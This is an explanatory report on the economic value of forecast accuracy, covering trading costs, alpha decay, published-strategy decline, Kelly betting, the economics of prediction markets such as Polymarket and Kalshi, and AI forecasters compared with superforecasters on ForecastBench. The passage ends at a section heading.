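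Campbell and Thompson apply the formula to a forecast based on how share prices compare with companies' average earnings over the previous ten years. The forecast has an R² of 0.43% and raises the average return by 36%. For an investor with fairly ordinary caution, the increase is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

The formula assumes that investors care only about the average and variance of next month's return, know how the predictor relates to returns, and can borrow or bet against the market. Part of the gain is a reward for taking more risk. In the 42% example, the standard deviation of the investor's return rises by about 19%. An investor who kept risk constant would gain about 19% instead of 42%.

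Campbell and Thompson calculate the yearly fee an investor would pay for various forecasts if stocks had to make up between 0% and 150% of the portfolio. Fees of half a percentage point were common, before subtracting the cost of the extra trading.

The gain is roughly proportional to R² when R² is small, and R² is the square of the correlation, so doubling a small correlation roughly quadruples the gain. Grinold's information ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, only doubles. The gain grows faster because investors who trust a better forecast also bet more on it, which multiplies the effect of the higher return per unit of risk. Large values of R² would therefore be so profitable that Campbell and Thompson advise investors to suspect that a highly successful formula is spurious.

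### What trading costs leave

Suppose a stock rises or falls by 2% during each bet. A trader who is right 51% of the time gains 0.04% per bet on average, or 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A trader who is right 51.5% of the time gains 6 basis points. If buying and later selling costs 4 basis points, the first trader makes nothing and the second keeps 2 basis points, so the second trader's whole profit comes from the extra half-point of accuracy. If it costs 7, both would lose money by trading, and the extra half-point is worth nothing. Trading costs therefore create a threshold like the one in the second port's case, where small improvements had no value until the forecast was good enough to act on.

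Large orders cost more because they move the price against the trader. Suppose this is the only cost, and each $1 million in an order adds 1 basis point to the cost of the whole order.

| | Right 51% of the time | Right 51.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before costs | 4 basis points | 6 basis points |
| Most profitable order | $2 million | $3 million |
| Profit per bet after costs | $400 | $900 |
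| Profit on 2,500 bets | $1 million | $2.25 million |

The more accurate trader earns more than twice as much by placing larger orders and keeping a larger margin on them. Neither trader can earn more by raising more money from clients. At 51% accuracy, the cost of trading a $4 million order would equal its gain. This limit is called the strategy's capacity, and because of it, a high percentage return in a small test may yield very little money.

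### When a signal goes stale

In trading, alpha is the return beyond what the risk taken would explain. Traders use "alpha decay" for two processes. A single prediction loses value within minutes or days as the price comes to reflect the information, and a method of prediction can lose value over years as other traders adopt it.

News can quickly lose its value to traders. When companies in the Lopez-Lira and Tang study made news overnight, the stocks that GPT-4 rated good outperformed those it rated bad by an average of 3.06 percentage points before anyone could trade at the opening price. The gap grew by another 0.34 points that day and 0.19 the next, then stopped growing. About 85% of the response therefore came before the first possible trade.

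A delay of hours also reduced the gains from news released during the trading day. A trader who acted on good news 15 minutes after its release gained about 0.30% by the close of the next day, while one who waited until the market closed on the first day gained only 0.12%. Trading early can matter more than being slightly more accurate, which is why some firms race to trade first.

A method that relies on short-lived signals can still work for years, because new headlines appear every day. But it requires constant trading, and the GPT-4 strategy turned over about 190% of its portfolio daily. From October 2021 to May 2024 it returned about 700% before costs. With a cost of 5 basis points for each purchase and later sale, the return fell to a little over 300%. At 10 basis points it fell to a little over 100%, and at 20 the strategy was unprofitable.

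Moving only a quarter of the way towards the new portfolio each day cut turnover to about 46%. This barely reduced the Sharpe ratio before costs, from 2.97 to 2.89, and with trading costs of 10 basis points the slower version's ratio was slightly higher, at 1.34 against 1.29. A forecast that stays useful for longer would require less trading, so extending a forecast's horizon can be worth as much to a trader as raising its accuracy.

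### When others have the same forecast

New headlines do not help a trader whose rivals have learned to read them equally well. The standard model of this competition starts from *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985). In that paper, an informed trader knows what an asset is worth, and other people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Dealers see only the total of all orders and set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total. Heavy buying raises the price because some of it may come from the informed trader, who therefore limits their trading to avoid revealing too much.

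Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the solution for n informed traders who trade once. The gap between the asset's true value and the dealers' initial estimate of it is v, and each unit of orders moves the price by λ.

1. Each informed trader chooses the order that maximises their own profit. They allow for the effect of their order on the price they pay, but not for the harm it does to the other informed traders.
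2. The best order for each is v/[λ(n + 1)]. Together these orders move the price, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way to the true value.
3. This leaves a profit of v/(n + 1) on each unit.
4. The dealers know how many informed traders there are and choose λ accordingly. The informed traders' total expected profit is then proportional to √n/(n + 1).

If the asset is worth $10 more than the dealers thought, a lone informed trader makes $5 per unit, while ten informed traders each make 91 cents per unit. The table gives expected profits as a share of what a lone informed trader would earn.

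| Informed traders | How far the price moves towards the true value | Total profit | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 94% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 75% | 15% |
| 10 | 91% | 57% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 99% | 20% | 0.2% |

The first rival reduces the original trader's profit more than any later rival does. Total profit falls by only 6%, but the original trader loses more than half of what it earned alone. A fruit grower, by contrast, loses nothing when the neighbours hear the same frost warning.

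Exclusive use of a signal can therefore be worth more than accuracy. In this model, a lone trader's profit is proportional to the correlation between their signal and the true value. A lone trader with a correlation of 0.5 earns 50% of the maximum, slightly more than each of two traders earns when both know the true value exactly.

Competition reduces profits less when traders make different mistakes. Suppose ten traders each have a signal of an asset's value, with independent errors whose variance is 3.5 times that of the value itself. By the formula of Dridi and Germain, together they earn about 75% of what a single trader who knew the value exactly would earn. If all ten knew the value exactly, they would together earn 57%, because they would all trade heavily on the same information. Adding more traders with equally noisy signals still drives total profit towards zero, but more slowly.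 By this reasoning, a forecasting model that a hundred funds rent from one supplier should lose its trading value faster than a hundred models the funds built separately.

The model leaves out risk and the cost of obtaining information, and its traders trade only once. Dridi and Germain cite research on repeated trading that finds prices absorb information faster when more traders have it. The two kinds of decay are therefore connected, because when more traders adopt a method, each of its signals also loses value sooner.

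### How much published signals lose

Academic publication tests this theory because it gives everyone a method that few people knew. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 characteristics that published studies had found to predict which US stocks would outperform others. One was momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. For each characteristic, they calculated the return from buying the most promising fifth of stocks and betting against the least promising fifth.

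During the years the original studies covered, these strategies earned an average of 0.58% a month. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the data and publication, a gap that averaged 56 months, and 58% lower after publication.

Overfitting is one reason for the decline. Researchers try many ideas, and those that happened to work well in the available data are more likely to be published, but that luck should not carry over to new data. Some traders probably also learned of the findings from early drafts, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that overfitting could explain. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the published papers.

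Several details suggest that competition among traders reduced the returns after publication. Returns fell further when the stocks involved were cheap to trade. Trading volume in those stocks rose after publication, and investors bet more heavily against the ones identified as poor in the research. The returns of a newly published strategy also began to move more closely with those of other published strategies, as they would if the same funds were trading them all. Yet about 42% of the original return remained.

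In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), two of whom worked at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, found a similar loss by another measure. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and kept the 60 that had worked reasonably well in the original period. After publication, the Sharpe ratio fell by an average of 43%. Each later year of publication added about five percentage points to the expected loss.

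Investors who trade large sums would have kept less than this, because most of the strategies relied partly on companies too small for large orders. In an index of about 1,000 large US companies from 2002 to 2018, the median strategy had only 17% of its original Sharpe ratio. Part of the shortfall arises because fewer stocks allow fewer bets, and a simple adjustment for this raises the figure to 37%.

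Even the returns that survived publication were hard to earn. An investor who reads about a new strategy has to decide how much money to move into it from an ordinary market fund, using only data from before publication. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, studied 177 strategies and found that the average alpha after publication was clearly positive if investors could choose the best amounts with hindsight, but close to zero if they had to choose in advance. Allowing for the usual decline after publication did not change this. Investors could still profit by combining many strategies and betting cautiously on each.

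### Competition or overfitting

Suppose the average return on 100 strategies falls by half. All 100 may have been real, with competition taking half the profit from each, or 50 may have been real and still work as well as before, while the other 50 never worked. The average falls by the same amount either way, but secrecy would protect the profits only in the first case, and better statistical tests would help only in the second.

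Falck and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by examining which strategies lost most. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in losses. This fits either explanation, since researchers may have been searching harder for results while hedge funds were becoming quicker to copy published strategies. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%. Strategies lost more if their formulas had more steps, or if their original success depended on a small number of stocks or a few extreme returns. Measures of how easily other investors could trade a strategy added almost nothing.

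Falck and colleagues also found that the decline was very fast and began about a year and a half before publication. Early drafts were already circulating by then, but they thought competition might not fully explain such a fast decline. Their evidence against competition is weaker than it looks, because company size and trading liquidity show only roughly how much money will flow into a strategy. They acknowledge that better measures could change the balance of evidence.

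A more serious problem for the view that publication causes the decline is that returns on unpublished strategies fade about as much. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to build 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory about which should matter. They selected those that had predicted returns well in the same years as 173 published predictors. In later years, the published predictors kept 52% of their original returns and the selected ratios kept 50%. For a strategy that had earned 1% a month, that difference is 0.02% a month.

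If unpublished ratios lose as much as published predictors, something other than publication may have caused at least some of the 32 points of loss that McLean and Pontiff attribute to it. But many of the best mined ratios captured the same patterns as published work, such as poor returns at companies that invest heavily, so traders who acted on the published work would have reduced the profits from both.

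The mined ratios also provide some of the best evidence that competition reduces trading profits. Chen and colleagues selected the 20 kinds of ratio that had predicted returns most reliably from 1963 to 1980. Their returns did not decline on average from 1981 to 2004, which would be very unlikely if their early success had been luck. After 2004, their returns were typically only 20% to 50% of the original level. Overfitting cannot explain a decline that starts more than 20 years after the end of the data used to select the ratios. Cheaper trading and faster access to company accounts could explain it by letting more investors compete for the same profits, whether or not a journal article had drawn attention to them.

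Evidence from other countries is mixed on whether profits fade because of competition or because the original findings were overfit. Returns on published predictors fall reliably after publication mainly in the United States. This fits competition better, since the US is where investors have the most money to put into such strategies. Predictors that were only accidents of US data also should not have worked abroad. But Falck and colleagues found that strategies discovered in US data had, on average, only about 41% of their original Sharpe ratio in eight foreign markets, even after adjusting for the smaller number of stocks. Overfitting probably explains some of that gap, although differences in accounting rules could also contribute, and most of the foreign data come from after publication.

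Overfitting and competition therefore probably both contribute, though their exact shares are uncertain. The owner of a private strategy can best judge which is responsible by when the returns fall. If they halve in the first months of real trading, the strategy was probably overfitted, because rivals have had little time to discover it. If they hold up for years and then weaken, competition is the more likely cause.

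### Language models that read the news

Overfitting is less of a concern with Lopez-Lira and Tang's GPT-4 strategy because the model was not trained to predict share prices and its training data ended in September 2021, just before the test began. The October 2025 version of the study covers about 159,000 headline-company pairs. The strategy's Sharpe ratio for overnight news, before trading costs, fell steadily.

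| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang link the decline to the spread of language models among investors, but they call the evidence only suggestive and note that market conditions also changed. The Sharpe ratios are also imprecise because the periods are short. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, so it is about 2 for the first figure, 1 for each of the next two and 1.5 for the last. Chance could easily explain the fall between 2022 and 2023, but the fall from the first period to the last is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

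The timing fits less well, because the largest fall, from 6.54 to 3.68, came almost entirely before investors could use ChatGPT or GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Hedge funds had begun adopting other generative AI during 2022, which may explain part of the fall. No ordinary investor could have earned the early returns, because the model that produced them was not yet available.

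By 2024, there may have been little profit left after trading costs. Over the whole test, costs of 10 basis points lowered the Sharpe ratio from 2.97 to 1.29. A similar reduction would have made the early 2024 ratio, which was 1.22 before costs, negative. The opportunities were also concentrated in small companies' shares, which large funds would struggle to trade. A change in GPT-4's rating predicted more than five times as large a price movement in these shares as in others, and the largest companies' prices did not drift after bad news.

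These results come from a model more than three years old, and investors now have access to much stronger ones. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory, a trader profits from the difference between the model's interpretation of the news and the interpretation already reflected in the price. A better model eliminates that difference once it is in general use, but until then its owner can profit wherever other investors still misread the news.

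Their comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 suggests where this might be. On reports of insiders trading their company's shares, which can be hard to interpret, GPT-4's ratings were worth 13.8 basis points more per headline over the following day. On dividend announcements, the difference was less than 1 basis point. A trader whose rivals already used GPT-3.5 would have gained almost nothing from reading dividend news more accurately, but could still have had an advantage on insider trades.

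## How prediction markets pay for accuracy, and who earns the money

Prediction markets trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents implies a chance of roughly 50%. Everyone eventually learns what each contract was worth, which makes it easier to tell accurate traders from lucky ones than in the stock market, where a share's true worth is never settled. The two largest prediction markets are Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. Economists can use those records to calculate what each Polymarket account won or lost.

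### What an edge is worth

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the event has a 55% chance of happening. A buyer gains 5 cents per contract on average, but how fast their wealth grows depends on how much they bet. A buyer with $10,000 will soon lose it all by staking everything each time, but will gain very little by staking only $1. In 1956 J. L. Kelly published a rule for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, and *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) applies it to these contracts.

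Write p for the price and q for the true chance, and suppose the trader knows that q is higher than p. The trader should stake a fraction (q − p)/(1 − p) of their wealth. The result multiplies their wealth by:

- q/p if the event happens
- (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't

Taking logarithms, so that repeated gains and losses add up, gives the average growth per bet:

growth = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

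If a contract costs 50 cents and has a true 55% chance of paying out, the trader stakes 10% of their wealth and ends up with 10% more or 10% less. The growth rate is 0.5% per bet. If the true chance is 60%, the trader stakes 20% and the growth rate is 2.0%. Doubling the edge quadruples the growth rate because the trader also bets twice as much, as the stock-market investor with a better forecast does. After 100 bets, typical wealth would be about 1.65 times the original with a 55% chance and 7.5 times with a 60% chance.

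The same edge is worth more when the event is nearly certain or very unlikely. A trader who knows that a 90-cent contract has a 95% chance of paying out can grow their wealth by 1.7% per bet, more than three times the growth from the same five-point edge at 50 cents.

In practice nobody knows the true chance. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) shows that a trader who follows Kelly's rule using an estimate grows their wealth at a rate equal to the market's error minus their own. The formula above gives the market's error when the price replaces p, and the trader's error when their estimate replaces p. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 55%, and the trader believes it is 60%. The trader is right that the contract is underpriced, but their estimate is about as far from the truth as the price is. They bet 20% of their wealth instead of the 10% that Kelly's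 rule gives for the true chance, and lose slightly in the long run. A trader with the same estimate who bet less could still profit.

If all traders followed Kelly's rule, the price would be the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Each outcome would leave their total wealth unchanged but move money from those who had thought it less likely to those who had thought it more likely, so traders with accurate records would gain influence over later prices.

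### What fees and spreads take

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studies a period when Kalshi charged anyone who accepted another trader's offer a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. If the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices is 50 cents and the cheapest offer is 51 cents, the fee is about 1.75 cents and the contract costs about 52.75 cents in total. A trader who puts the chance at 52% would therefore expect to lose money by buying it.

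| True chance (midpoint price 50 cents) | Growth per bet without costs | Growth per bet after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08% | no bet |
| 55% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| 60% | 2.01% | 1.06% |

Costs remove four fifths of the growth from a five-point edge but only about half from a ten-point edge, so raising the edge from five points to ten multiplies the growth rate after costs by about ten.

Small markets also limit how much a trader can bet. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a Kalshi contract on US inflation in May 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, a buyer could get only $33.60 worth at the best price of 32 cents, and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. Half of the contracts in their study attracted less than about $9,000 in total. The value of a bet also depends on when it settles. Growth of 0.5% is attractive if the bet settles tonight, but the money would usually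 earn more in a savings account if the bet takes a year to settle.

### Paying for forecasts directly

An ordinary exchange pays a good forecaster only if somebody else takes the other side of the bet, and for an obscure question there may be nobody. The economist Robin Hanson addressed this problem of thin markets in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* and developed the best-known solution in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). In his solution, a sponsor funds an automated market maker that always offers to trade and pays traders for improving its forecast.

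The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Under Hanson's rule, a trader who moves the market's probability from p to x receives the change in the log score, multiplied by an amount b that the sponsor chooses:

- b ln(x/p) if the event happens
- b ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)] if it doesn't

Suppose b is $1,000 and the market starts at 50%. Ana moves it to 60%, and then Ben moves it to 80%. If the event happens, Ana receives $182 and Ben $288. If it doesn't, Ana pays $223 and Ben $693. A trader who believes the chance is q expects to earn the most by moving the market to q, so the rule rewards honest forecasts, as the Brier score does.

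The trader's expected payment is then b times Kelly's growth rate. If b is $1,000, correcting a price from 50% to 55% earns $5 on average, and correcting it to 60% earns $20. The two systems therefore reward accuracy in the same proportions, but under Hanson's rule the money comes from a sponsor who wants the forecast.

Ana and Ben together receive $470, the same amount one trader would have received for moving the price from 50% to 80% alone. However many people trade, a sponsor who starts a yes-or-no market at 50% can lose at most b ln 2, or $693 here. The blog post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that b should reflect how important the question is, and that a sponsor might reduce it once key information becomes public, since less information is then left to buy.

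Hanson's blog post *Elite-Only Financial Markets* describes a test of his rule using data from a forecasting tournament in which 1,300 people answered 147 questions. Those who traded under the rule made more accurate forecasts than those on a conventional exchange, mainly on questions with few traders. But Polymarket and Kalshi use conventional order books, in which people trade only with one another. According to *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026), this is because a market maker bound by Hanson's rule has to accept losses to informed traders, while one on a conventional exchange can post only the prices at which it expects to profit.

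### Who wins on Polymarket

The largest study of who earns the money is *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), which covers 588 million trades with a reported volume of $67 billion. Its dataset, *Polymarket Users* (2026), runs from November 2022 to March 2026 and measures each account's profit as its cash balance plus the market value of its open positions. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) adds up what buyers paid in the same trades and gets $24.6 billion. The $67 billion figure overstates the market's size, probably because it counts every contract at its full $1 payout.

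Akey and colleagues find that the top 1% of winning accounts took 76.5% of all profits. In *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), three of the researchers say that about 40% of users were in profit, so the top 1% of winners would be around 10,000 of the 2.5 million accounts. They are probably held by fewer than 10,000 people, since some people have several accounts.

Profits this concentrated do not prove that the winners are skilled. Suppose 100 people bet $10,000 each on fair coin tosses, and 10,000 people bet $10 each. About 50 of the large bettors win, gaining $500,000 in total, and about 5,000 of the small bettors win, gaining $50,000. The top 1% of winners then take about 91% of the profits without any skill.

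A trader can post an offer at a price they choose and wait for someone to accept it, or immediately accept an existing offer. Exchanges call the first trader a maker and the second a taker. Akey and colleagues find that successful traders mostly posted offers and tended to end up holding the winning side, while unsuccessful traders mostly accepted offers. An earlier draft of their paper, which Edelstein (2026) summarises in *Study*, covered fewer trades and estimated that an account that only posted offers was nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one that only accepted them.

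Makers have an advantage partly because they get better prices. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), a blog post summarising the study of the same title, reports that about one in five losing accounts would have made money if they had not paid the cost of trading immediately.

Makers also need to know what a contract is worth, because better-informed traders can accept offers that are too generous. Zang and colleagues examined about a day of Polymarket trading in contracts on whether bitcoin would rise or fall in the next five minutes. Regular makers gained $45,300, while ordinary traders lost $66,700. The makers earned 91% of their profit at settlement, from contracts they had bought cheaply and kept, and little of it earlier from the gap between buying and selling prices.

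Zang and colleagues think the makers profited because eager buyers pushed up the price of one side, leaving makers with the other side at a discount, and not because makers knew more about bitcoin. Makers need accurate probabilities to do this, but they earn their profit by recognising other traders' mistakes rather than by discovering something new about the world. Market making is also risky, and the researchers told Investments & Wealth Review that market makers had both the largest gains and the largest losses.

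### The price of a long shot

Kalshi doesn't publish account records, but its data include which side of each trade was the maker. Bürgi and colleagues used 313,972 prices, counting both sides of each trade, for 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They took the prices from the close of trading and from up to ten days before. More expensive contracts won more often, and prices became more accurate as the close approached. But contracts costing less than 10 cents won far less often than their prices implied, and their buyers lost over 60% of their money. Buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias, and it has long existed in horse and sports betting.

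The average contract lost about 20% before fees, even though one trader's loss is another's gain, because the average gives every contract equal weight, whatever its price. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyer loses an average of 2 cents, or 40%. The trader on the other side pays 95 cents, wins 97% of the time, and gains an average of 2 cents, or about 2%. The two returns average −19%.

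Makers lost 9.6% on the average contract and takers lost 31.5%, including fees. Makers received better prices, paid no fees in this period, and bought fewer of the cheapest contracts. On contracts costing 50 cents or more, makers earned 2.6%.

To explain the pattern, Bürgi and colleagues build a model in which traders disagree about probabilities and those with the strongest views accept offers without waiting. Disagreement alone cannot reproduce makers' losses on cheap contracts. The model fits if traders also slightly overestimate small chances, treating a true 5% chance as about 9% on average. That error nearly doubles what they will pay for a contract worth 5 cents.

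Bürgi and colleagues suggest three reasons why competition had not removed the 2.6% return available within days. The markets were small, few people may have known about the bias, and the bets are risky. The return had a standard deviation of 33%, so a trader would need about 640 independent bets before the expected gain was twice its standard error. The bias did appear weaker in early 2025 than in 2024.

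The long-shot bias is also less consistent on Polymarket. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find that buyers of contracts below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, but the margin of error includes zero. When they group related contracts by event and weight each event equally, buyers of the same contracts gained 4.1 cents per dollar. Sports contracts show no bias. A trader's returns from selling every long shot would therefore have depended heavily on which events attracted the most money.

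### Skill or luck

Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung (2026) tried to identify which traders were skilled, using 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko (2026) describes their test in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. They kept the events, prices, amounts and timing of each account's trades, but chose at random, for each event, whether to swap the account's buys and sells. They swapped all of an account's trades on an event together because those bets often depend on each other. They repeated this 10,000 times and called an account skilled if its real profit was higher than its profit in at least 95% of the random versions.

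By this test, 3.14% of accounts were skilled winners. Another 29% made money but could easily have done so by luck. The skilled accounts and a small number of market makers took just over 30% of the gains, and the lucky winners took nearly all the rest. Ranking accounts by profit is therefore a poor way to find good forecasters. crypto.news reports in *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds* that only 12% of the top earners were in the skilled group, and that about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a different sample of events.

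An account with no skill has about a 5% chance of passing a test like this, so the 3.14% figure is weak evidence of skill by itself. The repeat test is much stronger evidence. In a random split of the events, 44% of the accounts skilled on one set were also skilled on the other. Luck would produce about 5%, and studies of mutual fund managers have found roughly 10%.

The skilled accounts' trades also predicted the next movement in prices and the final outcomes. Gomez-Cram concludes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts are responsible for most price discovery. The majority produce most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate, and their losses pay the informed minority.

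Akey and colleagues are more doubtful. They find that accounts that do well one month do only modestly better the next, and warn that even this may reflect sample selection instead of skill. People who lose tend to stop trading, so the remaining accounts are not typical.

In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) give an example of how the choice of sample can exaggerate persistence. They selected 1,101 accounts with good records and predicted whether each would make money the following week. Using the previous week's result and trading activity improved the Brier score from 0.249 to 0.228. But when they excluded accounts whose profit the week before was exactly zero, the best score was 0.246, against 0.248 for a constant forecast. An idle account probably stays idle, and the test counts it as unprofitable in both weeks.

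The studies disagree partly because they measure skill differently. A month's profit can depend on one large bet, which hides skill, while the test by Gomez-Cram and colleagues combines an account's results across many events. Their random split of the data makes skill look more durable than it may be. If a method worked throughout 2024 and then stopped, its users would probably pass on both halves of the data. A trader deciding whether to continue needs to know whether past skill predicts later results.

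*Whether Is Not When* (2026) examines groups of contracts on the same event with different deadlines, such as June and September. It measures the profit from predicting when the event would happen separately from the profit from predicting whether it would. It also splits the data into an earlier and a later half. Of the accounts that appeared skilled at timing in the earlier half, 22.5% also had significant profits in the later half, compared with 9% of other accounts. The study estimates that between 1.4% and 3.8% of regular traders in these contracts were truly skilled at timing, and that almost none were skilled at predicting whether events would happen.

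These results make it likely that a small group of traders has real skill, but that the skill is less persistent than the 44% figure suggests. It may also be limited to particular subjects, since being good at pricing basketball games doesn't show that a trader can predict wars.

### Profits without forecasting

The test by Gomez-Cram and colleagues cannot distinguish a careful analyst from someone with secret information. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an army master sergeant with using classified information about a military operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. Someone who made only one such bet would not be counted among the skilled traders, because the test needs results from many events.

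Nechepurenko cites an estimate by Mitts and Ofir that suspiciously well-timed or unusually large bets earned $143 million on Polymarket between 2023 and early 2026. These profits are unusual but do not prove insider trading. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that inside information was unlikely to explain their profits.

Both findings can be true if insiders are common only in certain markets. In the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), long shots on military events won 52% of the time, far more often than cheap contracts usually do. The group's later study, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, found that one class of accounts consistently bet first on major military events and earned the highest returns. Larger traders and automated accounts followed them and took most of the profit. These followers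 only need to read the public blockchain quickly and don't have to form their own view of the event.

Slower traders find it harder to follow successful accounts. Jia and Sun built a system that copied such accounts' purchases with bets of about $1. Its 20 real purchases lost $3.04 in total, and the median purchase cost a cent more per contract than the original trader had paid. In a larger simulation, 283 purchases made $44, but one bet on the cryptocurrency ether made $56, so the rest lost about $12 in total. Twenty real bets are too few to show that copying never works.

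A trader can also profit by influencing the result. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) labels 821 of 243,155 accounts in five-minute contracts as manipulators. To be labeled, an account had to trade in at least five manipulated periods and make at least $2,000 in them, so the label may include people who traded well in those periods without manipulating them. Profits from manipulation reflect no forecasting ability, and manipulation makes the market's probabilities less useful to everyone else.

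### What the profits say about the worth of accuracy

Accurate traders' profits, like the coffee trader's million dollars, come from the people they trade with, so the size of those profits depends on how wrong those people are and how much they bet. If everyone on Polymarket became an excellent forecaster, prices would be more accurate, but profits from forecasting would almost disappear.

Some traders may find their losses worthwhile for reasons that have little to do with the value of accurate prices. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* followed nearly 12,000 accounts for six weeks in 2026, and the median account lost less than $2, a low price for entertainment. But a third of the accounts with at least 1,000 trades lost more than $1,000. A hotel owner who buys contracts on a hurricane may also accept losing money on average in return for a payment when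 the storm comes.

Poorly informed traders' losses help pay for accuracy. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* sets out the standard argument that without these traders, informed trading would become less profitable and people would stop collecting information. Hanson similarly argues that if only elite forecasters could trade, they would compete for a much smaller pool of profits, and the market might need a subsidy to stay accurate.

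Some evidence suggests that prices are more accurate where more money is at stake. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices before the 2024 US elections with poll-based forecasts, using Brier scores, where lower is better. For the presidency, Kalshi and three other betting markets without limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for the poll-based forecasts. PredictIt, where nobody could invest more than $850 in a contract, scored 0.219. In 24 House races, which attracted less than $250,000 in total, Kalshi scored 0.241 and FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model scored 0.192. The presidential scores come from a single outcome, so they mainly show that the markets gave Donald Trump a better chance than the polls did and that he won. The House result fits the theory better, although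 those markets had also been open for only six days.

Even if money makes prices more accurate, it goes to the questions people like to bet on. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, buyers spent about 90% of their money on sports, politics and cryptocurrencies. They spent 0.7% on weather, or about $156 million over more than three years, although better hurricane wind forecasts alone save an estimated $2 billion per storm. Trading profits don't measure how much these forecasts matter, because people who use a price to plan an evacuation or a business pay the traders nothing.

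A subsidised market can direct money to forecasts whose accuracy is useful. Perfect storm forecasts would save the first port in the cost-loss example an average of $90,000 per decision. The port could sponsor a storm market under Hanson's rule, starting at the 10% base rate with b set at $1,000. If traders always found the right answer, it would pay them an average of only $325, which would not cover the cost of running a good weather model. Raising b a hundredfold would increase the average payment to $32,500 and still leave the port $57,500 better off. The second port could use the market price for free and save $50,000.

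## AI forecasters compared with market prices

A trader in a prediction market makes money by knowing something the price does not yet reflect. The best AI systems now forecast elections, interest rates and similar events about as accurately as very good human forecasters. There is much less evidence that their forecasts contain information missing from market prices.

### ForecastBench and the report of parity

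ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main public comparison between AI and expert human forecasters. Each round has 500 questions about the future, so models cannot have seen the answers in training. Half are market questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and INFER. The rest are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict.

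The human benchmark comes from 39 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have answered other questions since then, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traces the calculation for market questions through the benchmark's public code:

1. On the 57 market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market price had 0.1003. The difference, −0.0173, is their adjusted score.
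2. The benchmark adds the average Brier score of market prices over all its market questions, 0.0769, which gives 0.0596.
3. It takes the square root, 0.244, and subtracts it from 1, which gives 75.6%.

The result is the Brier Index. As Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains, 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points. The best models had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, and the institute extrapolated that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

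Parity came slightly ahead of that schedule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, ranks Cassi AI's system first among the AI entries. The system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Cassi's system and the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind did not differ significantly from the superforecasters (p = 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others).

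Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, scoring 76.6% to their 75.6% in August. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

### Objections to the comparison

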